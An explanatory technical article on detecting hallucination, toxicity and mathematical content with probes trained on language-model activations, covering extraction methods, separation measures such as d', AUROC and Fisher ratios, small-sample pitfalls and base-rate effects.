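# Detecting hallucination, toxicity and mathematical content from a language model's activations

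## What it means to detect something from a model's activations

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can save. Detecting something from activations means training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the saved numbers to guess a property of the text, such as whether an answer is false, a comment is abusive, or a passage is mathematics. The probe is usually linear, and training it doesn't change the language model.

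A second language model could instead read the text and give a verdict, but that is expensive. A probe reuses numbers that the first model had to compute anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their best probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a roughly million-fold saving in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

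A probe can also flag an invented name or date before the model finishes the sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use probes to score every token as the model writes it.

Detection also has a scientific motive. If a linear probe can separate true answers from false ones, then the activations contain something that correlates with the difference, in a fairly simple form. But the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the standard distinction that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it plays any causal role.

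### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers, in a fixed table. This starting vector, called the embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

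Then come the layers, a few dozen of them in most open models. Each layer computes an adjustment to every token's vector and adds it on. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the step as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + block(h(ℓ − 1)),

where h(0) is the embedding and h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the *residual stream*. The formula shows a single token and so hides an important detail. One part of each block, the attention part, also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, which is how "river" can alter the vector for "bank". The other part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately.

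For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vectors can hold information from the whole text. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

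Extracting activations means running a text through the model once and saving some of these vectors. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) keeps the last token's vector from every layer. Others use a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 after trying several, and Obeso and colleagues attach their probe 95% of the way through the network. There is no agreed rule for choosing tokens either. Researchers use the last one, average over all of them, or score each one and keep the highest score.

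These choices can change the result a lot. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) measured how well activations separate texts on one mathematical concept from all the other texts. It used AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Before any layer had run, the last token's embedding scored 0.49–0.50, as expected, since the embedding of a final full stop contains no information about the text before it. The average embedding over all tokens scored 0.90–0.91. Such an average is little more than a summary of which words occur, so vocabulary alone accounted for most of the separation. Averages from the later layers reached 0.95–0.97.

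Averaging over tokens can dilute a signal that appears in only a few of them, and the last token can miss it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that most tokens labelled as joyful scored well within the range of other tokens, and only a small minority gave a clear signal. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did badly at detecting high-stakes conversations, probably because detecting them depends on the whole conversation.

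### One detector, start to finish

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method, but the plain linear probe it uses for comparison is a good example of the standard method. For example, one run tests the probe with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers.

1. The model answers each question, under an instruction to be brief.
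2. A program checks whether the reference answer occurs in the model's text. If it does, the label y is 0. If not, y is 1, a hallucination.
3. The question and answer go through the model, and the researchers save the vector h at one layer and one token, just before the end of the answer.
4. A logistic regression turns h into a probability of hallucination: p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

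The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training means finding the weights that minimise the cross-entropy over N labelled examples,

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

which grows very large when the probe is confident and wrong. Nothing in Qwen3 changes.

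Mrykhin and Malykh trained their probe on 10,000 questions, used another 1,000 (the validation set) to pick the layer, and kept 17,944 more for the final test. The test questions have to stay out of both earlier steps because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of its training examples, and choosing the best of 36 layers can fit accidents of the validation set. On the test questions the probe reached an AUROC of 0.762, which means it scored a false answer higher than a correct one about three times in four.

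A hallucination probe trained on string-match labels detects, strictly speaking, the absence of a string. If the reference answer is "William Shakespeare" and the model writes "the Bard", a string match can count a correct answer as a hallucination, unless the list of accepted answers includes the nickname. Faults in the labels carry over in this way to any probe trained on them.

A good score also doesn't show that the activations were needed. The natural control is a second classifier that is given only the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used this control when predicting whether a model's step-by-step solution to a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. From the first step alone, a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.59. The activations therefore contained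 information about the eventual error that word frequencies did not, though a stronger text classifier might have closed some of the gap.

### What the three labels refer to

The recipe is the same for all three tasks. Only the labels change, and they refer to quite different sorts of thing.

Mathematical content is a property of the text, so anyone can label it by reading. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) uses "3\*1-2=?" as a positive example and "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" as a negative one. The negative example is well chosen because its answer is a number but requires no calculation, so a probe can't succeed merely by detecting numerical topics. Someone must still decide what counts as mathematical. Kisako and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish equations (in symbols or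 spelled out) from ordinary language, then tested it on school word problems, such as one about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. The classifier labelled them all as language, so "arithmetic" in that experiment meant something close to "equation".

Toxicity is a judgement that people make about a text. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Perspective API's public description of its comment-scoring service, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. By this definition, "You're a moron, get lost" is toxic and "I think your second figure is out of date" is not. But the definition depends on how somebody would react, and people react differently. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, note that raters disagree even about "I don't like you",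 and argue that no string of words is toxic by itself. A slur can be an insult from an outsider and a mark of solidarity within the group, and an obscene message in Chinese has no effect on someone who can't read it.

Even if only part of that argument is right, it creates a difficulty for a probe, because the activations come from the text given to the model, and that text usually leaves out the audience. Sometimes the text includes a little more of the situation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as raters, has them rate a comment on a scale from "Not toxic" through "Hard to say" to "Very toxic", either alone or with the comment it replies to. The same words can then get two different labels. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found that separation in language models' activations got worse as the categories went from clearly distinct domains to ambiguous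 ones. It names hate speech as a concept without an agreed boundary, so some of the loss in separation may well come from the labels.

Hallucination is a relation between the text and something outside it, either a source document or the world. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a summary that places it in Rome. The summary is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Judged against the world, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false whatever document the model was given. The two standards can give different answers. If the source were a short story in which the tower has moved to Rome, a summary that placed it in Paris would be true of the world but unfaithful to the story.

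*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how "hallucination" once meant output without support in the input and came to include fluent content that is wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from factual error and defines it as inconsistency with either the input or the training data. Under this definition, a model that names last year's prime minister because its training data ended last year has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also favours the stricter usage and warns that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Many probing experiments still use the looser sense and count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

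Detecting "maths" can mean recognising mathematical content or judging whether it is correct. A probe for mathematical content should give both "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" a high score. A probe for correctness, like that of Yuan and colleagues, has to identify the second as wrong, so good performance at recognising mathematics is no evidence that a probe can do this. Judging correctness is much closer to detecting hallucination, although a calculator can check a sum without consulting any source. There is evidence that activations contain the information a correctness probe would need. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes recover both the answer the model is about to give and the correct answer, mostly in experiments on one small model, Gemma 2B.

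### Who wrote the answer

Experiments on hallucination also differ in where the false answers come from. In a *written-answer test*, researchers prepare true and false answers and feed them to the model. In an *own-answer test*, the model generates its own answers and somebody labels them afterwards, as with TriviaQA above.

Written answers are convenient because every question can have one true and one false answer, which keeps hard questions from being concentrated in one class, and because the labels exist before the experiment starts. The risk is that the false answers can be recognized by how they were written. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested this with a score based only on word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer, with no access to any model. The score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote, but was at chance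 on two collections of freely generated answers. *PARALLAX* criticizes datasets that put the correct and the false answer into the same prompt, a worse flaw that written-answer tests can avoid. Still, a probe's score of 0.95 on such a dataset is very little evidence that it detects hallucination.

A model's own answers are closer to what a detector would be used on in practice, but labelling them is laborious and error-prone. Obeso and colleagues had Claude check names, dates and citations by web search, and a human who rechecked 50 of them agreed in 84% of cases. Wrong answers are also more common on hard questions, so a probe may learn to recognise difficulty rather than error. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions still got higher error scores on average in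 the four models they list, though the gap was small in Qwen2.5-14B.

A small pilot by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, shows how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. On written answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then took the difference-of-means direction from those written answers, which runs from the average activation of the true ones to that of the false ones, and used it to score answers the same model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. The corresponding direction computed from the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the first.

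## How separation is measured and where the measures disagree

The difference-of-means direction in the pilot by Lee, Seo and Lim is the simplest way to reduce an activation to a single score. If μ₊ is the average activation of the positive class (false answers, say) and μ₋ that of the negative class (true answers), the direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

The score of an activation a is its position along that direction,

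s = (a · v) / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A trained probe does the same job with its weight vector w in place of v. Either way, each example ends up as one number, and the two classes become two piles of numbers that overlap to some degree.

The distance between the average activations of two groups means little on its own. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) measured the distance between the average factual and average hallucinated activations on HaluEval's questions, and found it was 58.9 in Gemma-2-2B but only 2.9 in Llama-3.2-1B. Yet a detector based on each activation's distances to the two averages had an AUROC of 0.98 in Llama and 0.73 in Gemma. One model's activations can be larger numbers than another's, so the distance between the averages has to be compared with the spread of the data.

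The *discriminability index*, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), makes that comparison:

d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the two classes and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If false answers score 5 on average and true ones 2, with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes, d' is 1.5. Some papers report the same quantity as Cohen's d. It has a use beyond detection: Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that it predicts how well adding v to the activations changes a model's behaviour, although hallucination was the main exception when *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used d' to choose layers.

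### From d' to AUROC

AUROC ignores the size of the gap and looks only at order. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, write it as an average over all pairs of a positive and a negative example:

AUROC = (1 / n₊n₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[sᵢ > sⱼ].

Here i indexes the n₊ positive examples and j the n₋ negative ones, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ties usually count as a half. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking their logarithm, leaves AUROC unchanged but can change d'.

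If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, though, one number determines the other:

1. Pick a random positive score S₊ and a random negative score S₋. AUROC is the probability that S₊ − S₋ is above zero.
2. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is m₊ − m₋ and its variance is σ₊² + σ₋².
3. The probability is therefore Φ((m₊ − m₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.
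4. That denominator is √2 times the denominator of d', so AUROC = Φ(d'/√2).

The two variances don't have to be equal. The last column below gives the accuracy of the best possible cut-off, Φ(d'/2), assuming equal variances and classes of equal size.

| d' | AUROC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 79% |
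| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3.09 | 0.99 | 94% |

AUROC changes little once the two classes are well separated. Raising d' from 3 to 4 increases AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.998, but cuts the error rate at the best cut-off by about two thirds, from 6.7% to 2.3%. Two detectors whose AUROC rounds to 0.99 can therefore have quite different error rates.

The conversion from d' to AUROC can fail badly when the scores aren't normal, because a few extreme values can greatly reduce d' while barely changing a measure based on order, such as AUROC. For example, if two classes have a d' of 3, adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 to a random 1% of the scores raises the variance from 1 to about 26 and lowers d' to 0.59. The formula would convert that to an AUROC of 0.66, but the real AUROC is still about 0.97 because 99% of the scores haven't changed.

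In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that d' correlated significantly with AUROC and two other measures across 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. In one dataset, for example, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, and the short-sighted choice is the positive class. Braun appended each answer letter to the question, recorded the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, and computed d' along the difference-of-means line for each dataset. The other two measures were the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two classes, and the overlap coefficient, which is the area that the two score distributions share. For normal scores with equal variances, all of these are functions of d', so agreement is expected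 if the scores were roughly bell-shaped. The result offers some reassurance that the measures agree in practice, but it comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice answers, and all the measures were taken along the same line.

### Distances in the full space

Some researchers skip the line and measure distances between whole activations. One such measure is a version of the Fisher ratio, which Cherukuri and Varshney define as

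F = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋).

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and tr is the trace, which sums the variances of all the dimensions. The numerator is the squared distance between the class means. The denominator includes the variation within each class in every direction.

The *silhouette score* comes from cluster analysis. For each example i, let aᵢ be the mean distance to the other members of its own class and bᵢ the mean distance to the members of the other class. Then

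silhouetteᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

and the score for the dataset is the average over all examples. It is near 1 when the classes form tight, distant clumps, and near 0 when an example is about as far from its own class as from the other.

The *Davies–Bouldin index* is, for two classes,

DB = (r₊ + r₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where r₊ and r₋ are the average distances of the examples from their own class mean. Lower is better here, and a value well above 1 normally indicates clusters that run into each other.

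These sound like natural ways to ask whether two classes are separate, and in two or three dimensions they are. They behave very differently in 4,000. Suppose that every dimension has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, that the dimensions are independent, and that the class means differ by 3 in one dimension and not at all in the other 3,999. A detector that looks along the right dimension has a d' of 3. The cluster measures come out like this:

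| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d' along the separating dimension | 3 / 1 | 3 |
| AUROC along it | Φ(3/√2) | 0.98 |
| Best accuracy along it | Φ(3/2) | 93% |
| Trace Fisher ratio | 9 / (4,000 + 4,000) | 0.0011 |
| Silhouette score | (89.49 − 89.44) / 89.49 | 0.0006 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | (63.2 + 63.2) / 3 | 42 |

The difference arises because the silhouette calculation uses distances across all 4,000 dimensions. For two random members of the same class, each dimension adds 2 to the expected squared distance, so the typical distance is √8,000, or 89.44. If the two examples come from different classes, the expected squared distance grows by 9, and the typical distance becomes √8,009, or 89.49. The class difference is real, but it is small compared with the variation within each class, which a detector can ignore.

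Two classes may therefore still be separable when their silhouette score is near zero, or when their colours are mixed together in a plot that shows only the two or three directions in which the activations vary most. Either result does show that class is not the main difference between activations.

The inference does work in the other direction. The variance of the scores along any single line can't exceed the total variance over all dimensions. It follows that

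d' ≥ √(2F)

along the difference-of-means line. A trace ratio of 2 guarantees a d' of at least 2, whereas a ratio of 0.0011 guarantees only 0.05 and is compatible with 3 or 30. So Cherukuri and Varshney are broadly right that high values indicate linear separability, as long as nobody reads low values as showing the opposite.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, follows concepts such as credibility and negation through the layers of 35 models using a separation measure S = √(2F), but warns that S need not rise and fall with linear separability. A few dimensions of the residual stream vary far more than the rest and dominate the trace. Adding one irrelevant dimension with a variance of 12,000 to the example above would cut the trace ratio to a quarter without making the classes any harder to tell apart. Henry uses S anyway because it needs no training and is numerically stable.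 Mahalanobis distance, the obvious alternative, takes the full covariance into account, but it requires inverting a matrix with millions of entries, which the data usually aren't enough to estimate accurately.

Papers use the name "Fisher ratio" for different quantities. Sahoo and colleagues divide by the mean variance per dimension, while the trace version divides by the sum, so their result is larger by a factor equal to the number of dimensions. In the 4,000-dimension example, their formula gives 4.5 and the trace version gives 0.0011. On toxic and harmless comments, they report a ratio of 4.23 for a small Qwen model with 896 numbers per activation, which would be a trace ratio of about 0.005. If the two classes have similar spreads, a trace ratio that small should go with a silhouette of about 0.002, but they report 0.245. Either toxic and harmless comments have very different spreads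 in that model, or the printed formulas don't quite match the calculation. In either case, comparing their 4.23 with another paper's Fisher ratio requires checking that both use the same denominator.

### Which line to project onto

There is also a Fisher ratio that depends on a direction w, and this is the one Fisher's discriminant analysis uses:

J(w) = (w · (μ₊ − μ₋))² / (wᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)w).

The denominator now counts only the variation along w. J is just ½d'² for the scores along w, so for normal scores AUROC is Φ(√J). Linear discriminant analysis picks the w that makes J as large as possible, which is

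w ∝ (Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

This direction is the difference of means corrected for noise. Multiplying the difference by the inverse covariance gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within the classes and more to those that vary little. If all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the corrected and uncorrected directions are the same.

When the variances differ, the correction can matter a great deal. For example, suppose the activations have only two independent dimensions. In the first, the class means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. In the second, the means are 3 apart and the standard deviation is 6. The difference-of-means direction gives the second dimension three times the weight of the first because its gap is three times as large, so most of the noise in the score comes from that dimension. The resulting d' is 0.56, for an AUROC of 0.65.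 On the same data, discriminant analysis, which is also linear, gives nearly all the weight to the first dimension and gets a d' of 2.06, for an AUROC of 0.93.

Logistic regression, the usual probe, finds its direction differently, by giving training examples near the boundary more weight than those far from it. It doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, but it can still learn to ignore a noisy dimension.

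For each of the 36 behaviour datasets, Braun computed d' along the difference-of-means line, the discriminant direction and the weights of a logistic regression, then tested whether the three sets of values ranked the datasets similarly. The logistic regression values correlated significantly with each of the others, but the difference-of-means and discriminant values did not correlate significantly with each other. A behaviour that is well separated along one line, relative to other behaviours, may therefore be only moderately separated along another. With only 36 datasets, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant, so the test could have missed a weak relationship.

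The comparison is also flawed because Braun measured separation on the same 500 positive and 500 negative activations used to fit the discriminant and logistic directions. Each Llama 2-7B activation has 4,096 dimensions, and when there are more dimensions than examples, some flat boundary will almost always divide the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. In Braun's plots, the positive and negative activations for one of the less steerable datasets overlap heavily along the difference-of-means line but separate completely along the discriminant direction. Complete separation was close to guaranteed, so held-out examples are needed to tell how much of it reflects a real signal that the difference-of-means line misses.

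In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) encountered the disagreement between directions when studying posts about self-harm. They took 400 social media posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection, with half of each set concerning self-harm. They recorded the last token's activation in four models, trained a logistic regression at each layer, and tested it on held-out posts. At the layer where the probe performed best, they also computed d' along the difference-of-means direction. The table adds the AUROC that each d' would imply if the scores were normally distributed.

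| Model | X-Sensitive: probe AUROC | d' | Implied AUROC | SH-Detection: probe AUROC | d' | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

For the Qwen and Llama models, the two approaches agree to within about 0.05, but for Gemma they disagree. Gemma's probe was the best of the four on X-Sensitive and practically tied for best on SH-Detection, but its d' was the lowest on both. How clearly Gemma seems to represent self-harm, relative to the other models, therefore depends on which measure is used.

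Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma's signal is spread over many dimensions and not concentrated in one direction. It may be spread over many dimensions, but a linear probe also scores posts along a single direction, so Gemma evidently has one that separates the SH-Detection posts with an AUROC of 0.97. That direction differs from the line between the class means. The two-dimensional example above produces the same pattern without any spreading, because one noisy dimension pulls the difference of means away from the direction that best separates the classes. A few posts with extreme scores would also produce it. Recomputing d' along a discriminant direction, on held-out posts, would help distinguish these explanations.

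The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. On SH-Detection, d' in Llama 3.2-3B peaked at 2.20 in layer 14, halfway through the network, while the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27.

### Separation from too little data

In one entry of that table, Qwen on X-Sensitive, the difference of means appears to do better (0.75) than the probe (0.70), even though the probe could choose any direction. The likely reason is that the probe was tested on posts it wasn't trained on, whereas Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe no such split for d'. Measuring separation on the same examples that defined the direction overstates the separation.

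A calculation shows by how much. Draw two groups of n examples from exactly the same distribution, with D independent dimensions of equal variance. The groups don't differ, but their averages will by accident, a little in each dimension. Adding up the accidents and projecting the examples onto the line between the two averages gives

d' ≈ √(2D/n).

With 4,000 dimensions and 500 examples per group, the apparent separation is 4, which the usual conversion turns into an AUROC of 0.998, even though the data are pure noise. Real activations vary mostly in a smaller number of directions, so the effective number of dimensions is lower and the apparent separation is smaller. With 50 effective dimensions and 200 examples per group, it would still be 0.7. Measuring on new examples removes this false separation entirely, because they did not contribute to the chance differences that produced it.

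Even on held-out examples, a small test set gives a noisy score. With 15 positive and 15 negative examples, a probe that is no better than chance will have an AUROC between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of tests. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54.

It can also be hard to say how many independent examples there are. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to provoke three kinds of failure in GPT-2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters. Some prompts gave the model almost no context ("The"), some were ambiguous ("The bank announced record levels of"), and some combined technical terms that had almost certainly never appeared together in its training data ("The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"). There were 15 prompts of each kind, and GPT-2 wrote 60 tokens after each one. That makes 900 activations per group, but they are not independent, because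 tokens in the same continuation share a topic, a style and most of their context. Tests that treated them as independent inflated significance by a factor of 4 to 16 compared with tests that used one average per prompt.

When measurements on tokens from the same prompt are correlated, the tokens contain less information than the same number of independent tokens. If the correlation between any two tokens in a prompt is only 0.1, then 15 prompts of 60 tokens each contain about as much information as 130 independent tokens. If it is 1, they contain only as much as 15. This dependence can also spoil a test of a probe if some tokens of an answer are in the training set and others are in the test set, because the probe can then succeed by recognising the answer rather than the property it is meant to detect.

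Korun's follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), used the same three kinds of prompt, but first rescaled the activations so that the main directions of variation had equal variance. One of its measures was an entropy, which is high when an activation resembles many clusters about equally and low when it resembles a few. With 15 prompts per group, the entropy, properly averaged by prompt, differed significantly between the groups in 90% of 20 runs. When Korun added 15 more varied prompts to each group, the figure fell to 5%, the rate of false positives expected at the usual 0.05 threshold when there is no difference.

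The twenty runs were a weaker check than they seemed, because each changed only the random seed for the generated text and kept the same 15 prompts. The result was stable for those prompts, but the runs couldn't show whether it would hold for other prompts of the same kind. GPT-2-small is far from current models, and Korun was looking for very small differences, so the numbers won't apply directly to current models. The design error can occur at any scale. For some purposes, a benchmark with thousands of answers to a few dozen question templates has a sample size of only a few dozen.

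### When positives are rare

AUROC needs no cut-off, but a working detector does. It has to flag an answer or let it pass. Each decision then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, hallucinations it flagged), false positives (FP, good answers it flagged), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The common summary scores are

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

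precision = TP / (TP + FP),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is high only if both are high. The false alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of answers without hallucinations that the detector flags.

Most experiments in this field use classes of equal or similar size, but in practice the positive class may be rare. If a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, its d' is about 2.6 and its AUROC is 0.96, which would count as excellent in most papers. On a balanced test set, its precision, accuracy and F1 are all 90%.

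Now suppose the detector checks 10,000 answers, of which 2% are hallucinations. It catches 180 of the 200 hallucinations but also flags 980 of the 9,800 good answers. Only 180 of its 1,160 flags are correct, so precision is about 16%, and F1 drops from 0.90 to 0.26. Recall, the false alarm rate and AUROC don't change, because they don't depend on how common hallucinations are.

Accuracy is also unchanged at 90%, but it is no longer a useful guide, because a detector that never flags anything would be 98% accurate here. F1 has a similar weakness on balanced data, where flagging every answer gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore a poor result on a balanced dataset, though it would be a very good one on a dataset with 2% positives.

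If the detector still catches 90% of the hallucinations at 2% prevalence, it can raise only 180 false alarms among the 9,800 good answers for half of its flags to be correct. That is a false alarm rate of 1.8%, which requires a d' of about 3.4, or an AUROC of 0.99. An increase in AUROC of only 0.03, from 0.96 to 0.99, therefore cuts false alarms from 980 to 180.

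## Comparisons that run the same detectors on several tasks

Most studies cover only one task. If a hallucination probe from one paper scores lower than a toxicity probe from another, the difference may come from the model, the layer, the amount of training data or the share of positives rather than the task. Tasks are easier to compare when a single team runs the same detectors on several datasets. Beaglehole and colleagues did this for hallucination, toxicity, harmful requests and untrue statements. They released a first version in 2025, with results for two Llama models and one Gemma model. *Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

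### Recursive feature machines

Their detector has a predictor at each layer that learns which directions of the activations matter for the label. A final predictor then combines the results from all the layers.

The predictor at each layer is a *recursive feature machine* (RFM), which builds on kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training examples, and an RFM also learns which differences should count when it measures similarity. It works as follows:

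1. Take the last token's activation xᵢ from each training text, with label yᵢ = 1 or 0. Define the similarity of two activations x and z as K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / c). The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. M is a matrix that can stretch some directions and shrink others. It starts as the identity matrix, so at first every direction counts equally.
2. Fit the predictor f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) by choosing weights αᵢ that bring f close to the training labels, with a penalty on large weights.
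3. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest.
4. Replace M with the *average gradient outer product*, M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. Directions that strongly affect the prediction now count for more in the distance, and the rest count for little.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new M. For most datasets there are eight rounds.

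The outer product multiplies each gradient by itself, so opposite gradients give the same result. This matters if, for example, the positive examples lie at both ends of some direction and the negative ones in the middle. The two class means are then the same, and no linear probe can separate the classes. Gradients of (3, 0) on one side and (−3, 0) on the other average to zero, but both have the same outer product, with a 9 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, so the RFM still finds the direction.

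The top eigenvectors of M are the directions that it stretches most. The detector projects each activation onto a few of them: two per layer for HaluEval, three for FAVA and one for ToxicChat. With two per layer, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give 64 numbers per text, in place of 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A second RFM then classifies the text from those 64 numbers. The version that uses linear regression for this last step takes only the top direction from each layer, which gives 32 numbers. Both versions train the final predictor on the validation examples, which were not used to train the first stage.

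Beaglehole and colleagues also tried linear and logistic regression in both stages, and detectors that use only the best single layer.

### Six datasets on one scale

The table gives the results of the best combined detector on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns are estimates worked out from the published scores.

| Dataset | What the detector has to find | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy if it flags nothing | Rough d' |
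|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | False answers | 93.8% | 0.939 | 50% | 3.1 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic messages to a chatbot | 96.2% | 0.729 | 92% | 2.6 |
| TruthGen | Untrue statements | 88.9% | 0.890 | 50% | 2.4 |
| HaluEval, general | Hallucinated replies to general queries | 84.6% | 0.721 | 67% | 2.1 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests to an AI agent | 82.1% | 0.815 | 50% | 1.8 |
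| FAVA | Passages with at least one hallucination | 68.4% | 0.652 | 54% | 0.9 |

Toxicity is the easiest of the six tasks by accuracy but only fourth by F1, almost level with HaluEval's general subset. Neither ranking is fair, because the share of positives differs so much between tasks. Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), one of the older methods, reached 92.6% accuracy on ToxicChat with an F1 of only 0.16. Those two scores are possible together only if at most about 8% of the messages are toxic, so a detector that never flags anything would be right at least about 92% of the time. On AgentHarm, where about half the requests are harmful, LAT had an F1 of 0.667 and an accuracy of 52%, as it would if it flagged nearly everything.

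The effect of the base rate can be removed, at least roughly. Write e for the share of all verdicts that are wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Since F1 = 2TP / (2TP + e) when TP is also a share of all examples,

TP = F1 × e / (2(1 − F1)).

For ToxicChat, e is 0.038 and TP is 0.051. If 7.5% of the messages are toxic, the detector catches 68% of them and raises false alarms on 1.4% of the rest. If the scores are normal with equal variances, d' = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate), which is 2.6 here. Assuming that 7% or 8% of the messages are toxic barely changes d'. Real scores are unlikely to be exactly normal, so differences of a few tenths in the last column mean little.

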